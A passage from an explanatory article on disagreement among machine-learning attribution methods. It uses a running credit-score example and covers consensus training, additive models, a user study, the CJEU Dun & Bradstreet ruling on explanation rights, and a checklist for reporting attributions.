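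An experiment with five neural networks shows the advantage of a partial order over averaging. The networks were trained on artificial data in which x1 and x2 play identical roles. Four networks ranked x2 above x1, while the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked x1 above x2. Averaging either the attributions or the ranks puts x2 first, although neither feature should be first. The partial order leaves x1 and x2 unranked relative to each other and places both above x3, as all five networks did.

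Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate the COMPAS risk score. They used Integrated Gradients to compare a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 6 to a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race accounted for part of the difference. But in some models whose training loss was at most 2% higher, race's share was negative. Age had a positive share and ranked first in all the models within that 2% limit.

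This result doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. The imitations had seven features, while the real system uses 137, and agreement among imitations isn't evidence of how the original works internally. The result does show that an analyst with only the best-fitting model would have made a claim about race that the data didn't support.

The same rule can apply to different methods for one model. Across the divisions in the Harsanyi set described earlier, a feature's share ranges from its main effect plus all its negative interactions to its main effect plus all its positive ones. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the book gets between 3 and 5, and the desk and lamp each get between 0 and 2. Every division therefore ranks the book first, but the order of the desk and lamp depends on the division.

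In the running model, the loan's share can have either sign and either feature can rank first, so the only safe conclusion is that the payment record didn't count against the applicant. If the analyst considers only Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, they can also safely say that the payment record mattered more than the loan. The analyst therefore needs to justify the list of candidate methods, because a short list can make a fragile conclusion look solid and one badly chosen method can rule out a useful conclusion.

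### Averaging the methods

Averaging the Shapley values, (0.1, 0.5), and Integrated Gradients, (−0.067, 0.667), with equal weights gives (0.017, 0.583). These shares still add up to 0.6, and the loan seems to help slightly. But if the Shapley values have weight w, the loan's share is −0.067 + 0.167·w, which is positive only when w is above 0.4. If w is one third, the loan seems to hurt.

The average is just another way to divide the interaction, and it has a weaker justification than either method. It gives the loan 5/12 of the interaction, compared with 1/2 under Shapley values and 1/3 under Integrated Gradients. Averaging makes sense for noisy estimates of the same target, such as repeated runs of KernelSHAP with different seeds, but the two numbers here are exact and have different targets. Including a slope in the average would be even worse, because its units don't match.

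Averaging over models is easier to justify. If a lender's score is the average of five networks' outputs, the average of their Shapley values is the Shapley value for that score. But as the example with x1 and x2 showed, the average can hide disagreement among the networks.

### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train neural networks to make accurate predictions and, at the same time, to have similar gradients and Integrated Gradients. In effect, training minimises

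(1 − λ)·prediction error − λ·agreement

where agreement is a weighted average of two correlations between the attributions, one for the scores and one for their ranks. Here λ sets how much agreement matters. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.)

With λ = 0.5, the gradient and Integrated Gradients put 96% of feature pairs in the same order on a California housing dataset, up from 87% with ordinary training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity price dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets in the study, the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

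The networks might have learned to produce agreement by making the explanations meaningless. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these among the top five features for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. This shows that the explanations still ignore useless features, but not that they rank the useful ones correctly.

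The training also made the networks more nearly linear. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, made networks about as linear but hardly improved agreement. This may be partly because slopes and shares can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear model, as in the earlier investment example. If so, part of the extra agreement comes from making two different quantities happen to coincide.

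More importantly, agreement between attribution methods doesn't make a model accurate. Suppose the lender replaces the running model with the additive formula −0.25 + 0.1·x1 + 0.5·x2, the equally weighted LIME fit from earlier. The gradient, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients now all give (0.1, 0.5). But the applicant at (1, 1) scores 0.35 instead of 0.6, and the new model no longer treats a loan as a bad sign for people who never pay on time. The explanations agree because the lender has removed the interaction, which may have been the most useful thing the old model learned. The new model also can't explain the old model's decisions.

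Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and they didn't test whether consensus helps people make better judgements. Their method is worth considering when a developer is training a new network anyway and can measure the loss of accuracy.

### Using models with well-defined contributions

A more direct solution is to use an additive model from the start, since its shares are unambiguous. With the whole dataset as the reference, Laberge and colleagues show that SHAP and expected gradients both credit feature j, whose term in the model is h_j(x_j), with

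h_j(x_j) − the average of h_j over the data

If accuracy requires a few interactions, the developer can add terms for particular pairs of features and report those terms separately.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. Tan and colleagues trained neural networks on several datasets, then trained simpler models to imitate them and scored both against the real outcomes. The first two rows below show errors, so lower is better. The other two rows show how well the model separates the two classes, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

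| Data | Neural network | Additive | Additive with pairs | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Credit applications (FICO) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Pneumonia patients | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 |

On the FICO and pneumonia data, the additive model did as well as the network, so there seems to be little reason to deploy the network and then argue about its attributions. On the bike data, the additive model's error was more than twice the network's, and interactions between pairs of features accounted for only part of the difference.

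Additive models still need care when features are correlated. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals in the bike data at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network. The additive explanation showed the expected bump in that range, but also one for the "feels like" temperature, which they hadn't changed. The shares of an additive model describe that model exactly, but the data may not be enough to determine which of two similar features is responsible for an effect.

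Freezing part of a non-additive model can also make contributions well defined. If we hold the factor x2² at its actual value of 1, the running model becomes 0.6·x1 and the loan contributes 0.6. Attribution graphs, which researchers introduced for language models in 2025, use this idea on a much larger scale. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt, so that many of the remaining effects add up. But the explanation then leaves out whatever determined the frozen part, which in the running model is the applicant's whole payment record.

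### What people can use

An explanation that includes interactions is only an improvement if its readers understand it. Tan and colleagues tested this with 50 people, all of them PhD students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a course in machine learning. Each person saw one explanation of the whole bike-rental network and answered questions about it. In the main comparison, 24 people saw either an additive explanation, drawn as one curve for each of five features, or a decision tree using the same features:

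| Result | Additive curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned the rush-hour peaks | 42% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

People used the additive curves better than the tree shown, and the curves were also slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.07 compared with 1.16. Trees can represent interactions, but only a much larger tree could benefit from this, and a tree with 64 end points was already too big to read comfortably.

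The result reversed for one task when the explanations used only two features. Everyone who saw the small tree could calculate the effect of a temperature change, compared with 14% of those who saw the curves. For an applicant who wants to know what a change would do, a few explicit cases may therefore work better than curves.

Each group in the main comparison had only about a dozen people, and Tan and colleagues defined the correct ranking partly by the sizes of the additive effects, which may have favoured the curves. No participant saw an additive explanation that included interactions, so we can't tell from this study whether ordinary applicants would understand "−0.4 for the loan, 0 for the payment record and +1.0 for the two together".

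### When the party being judged picks the method

A lender that has to justify a refusal may have a reason to pick a misleading attribution, unlike a developer who is looking for faults in a model. Suppose the lender requires a score of 0.7 and refuses the applicant at (1, 1), who scored 0.6. If the lender would rather not cite the loan as a reason, it can use Shapley values, which make the loan's share positive. To cite the loan, it can use Integrated Gradients instead. It could also get the answer it wants by changing the reference or the scale on which it stores a feature.

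Each of these explanations would be a correct calculation by a published method, so an outside accuracy test wouldn't expose the selection. The applicant sees one list and can't run the model to get another. The effect on the applicant is the same without bad faith, and many data scientists already choose between conflicting explanations by habit or reputation.

As a precaution, the lender can fix the method, reference and feature scales before it sees any applications, and use them for every applicant. It can report scores for specific changes, which leave less room for choice than shares do. It can also give an auditor access to the model, so that someone with no stake in the answer can try other methods.

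European law gives applicants some help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit assessment firm told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the firm sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

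The judgment of 27 February 2025 interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that:

- This is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough.
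- The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it.
- If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case. A national law can't rule out access to such information as a general rule.

The judgment suggests that, for a credit profile like this one, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, though it doesn't mention any attribution method. The lender can produce such an explanation by running the model with changed data. In the running example, it could report two scores that don't depend on how an attribution method divides the interaction: 0 without the loan, and −0.4 if the applicant had paid no bills on time.

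The lender would still choose which changes to mention, and could leave out an embarrassing one. But a regulator can detect a false statement of this kind by running the model once. A selective list of shares is much harder to challenge. The word "actually" in the judgment also seems to count against explaining a simplified copy of a model unless the copy closely matches the original, although the court didn't consider that question.

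### What to state with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It asks researchers to state five choices in particular: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Most methods involve only some of these. The earlier sections suggest several additions, such as the output explained and the remaining numerical error. For the running model, a complete statement could look like this:

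| What to state | Running model |
|---|---|
| Output | the credit score itself, not a probability calculated from it |
| Features and scales | size of the loan, from 0 to 1, and fraction of recent bills paid on time |
| Input and reference | (1, 1) compared with (0, 0), somebody with no loan and no bills paid on time |
| Meaning of absence | the feature takes its reference value of 0 |
| Quantity measured | shares of the difference of 0.6 |
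| Method and division | Shapley values, which split the interaction equally, giving (0.1, 0.5) |
| Path | none for Shapley values calculated from on/off outputs; a straight line for Integrated Gradients |
| Altered inputs | all four on/off combinations; for LIME, also their weights |
| Rule for passing scores back | none; needed for methods such as DeepLIFT |
| Numerical error | none, because the calculation uses every combination |
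| Interactions | −0.4 for the loan alone, 0 for the payment record alone, +1.0 together |
| Results that depend on the method | the sign of the loan's share, which is −0.067 with Integrated Gradients |
| Reason for the choices | why this reference and this division suit the reader's question |

The last three rows matter most when methods disagree. Someone who reads only "loan: 0.1" can't tell that another standard method gives a negative number. If the analyst can't give a reason for preferring an equal split, they should report the interaction undivided and can leave out the shares.

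An applicant doesn't need the whole table. The lender could write, "Your score is 0.6. With the same payment record and no loan, it would be 0. With the same loan and no bills paid on time, it would be −0.4. Your loan counts in your favour because you pay your bills on time." This explanation is true of the model, and the applicant can challenge each number in it.
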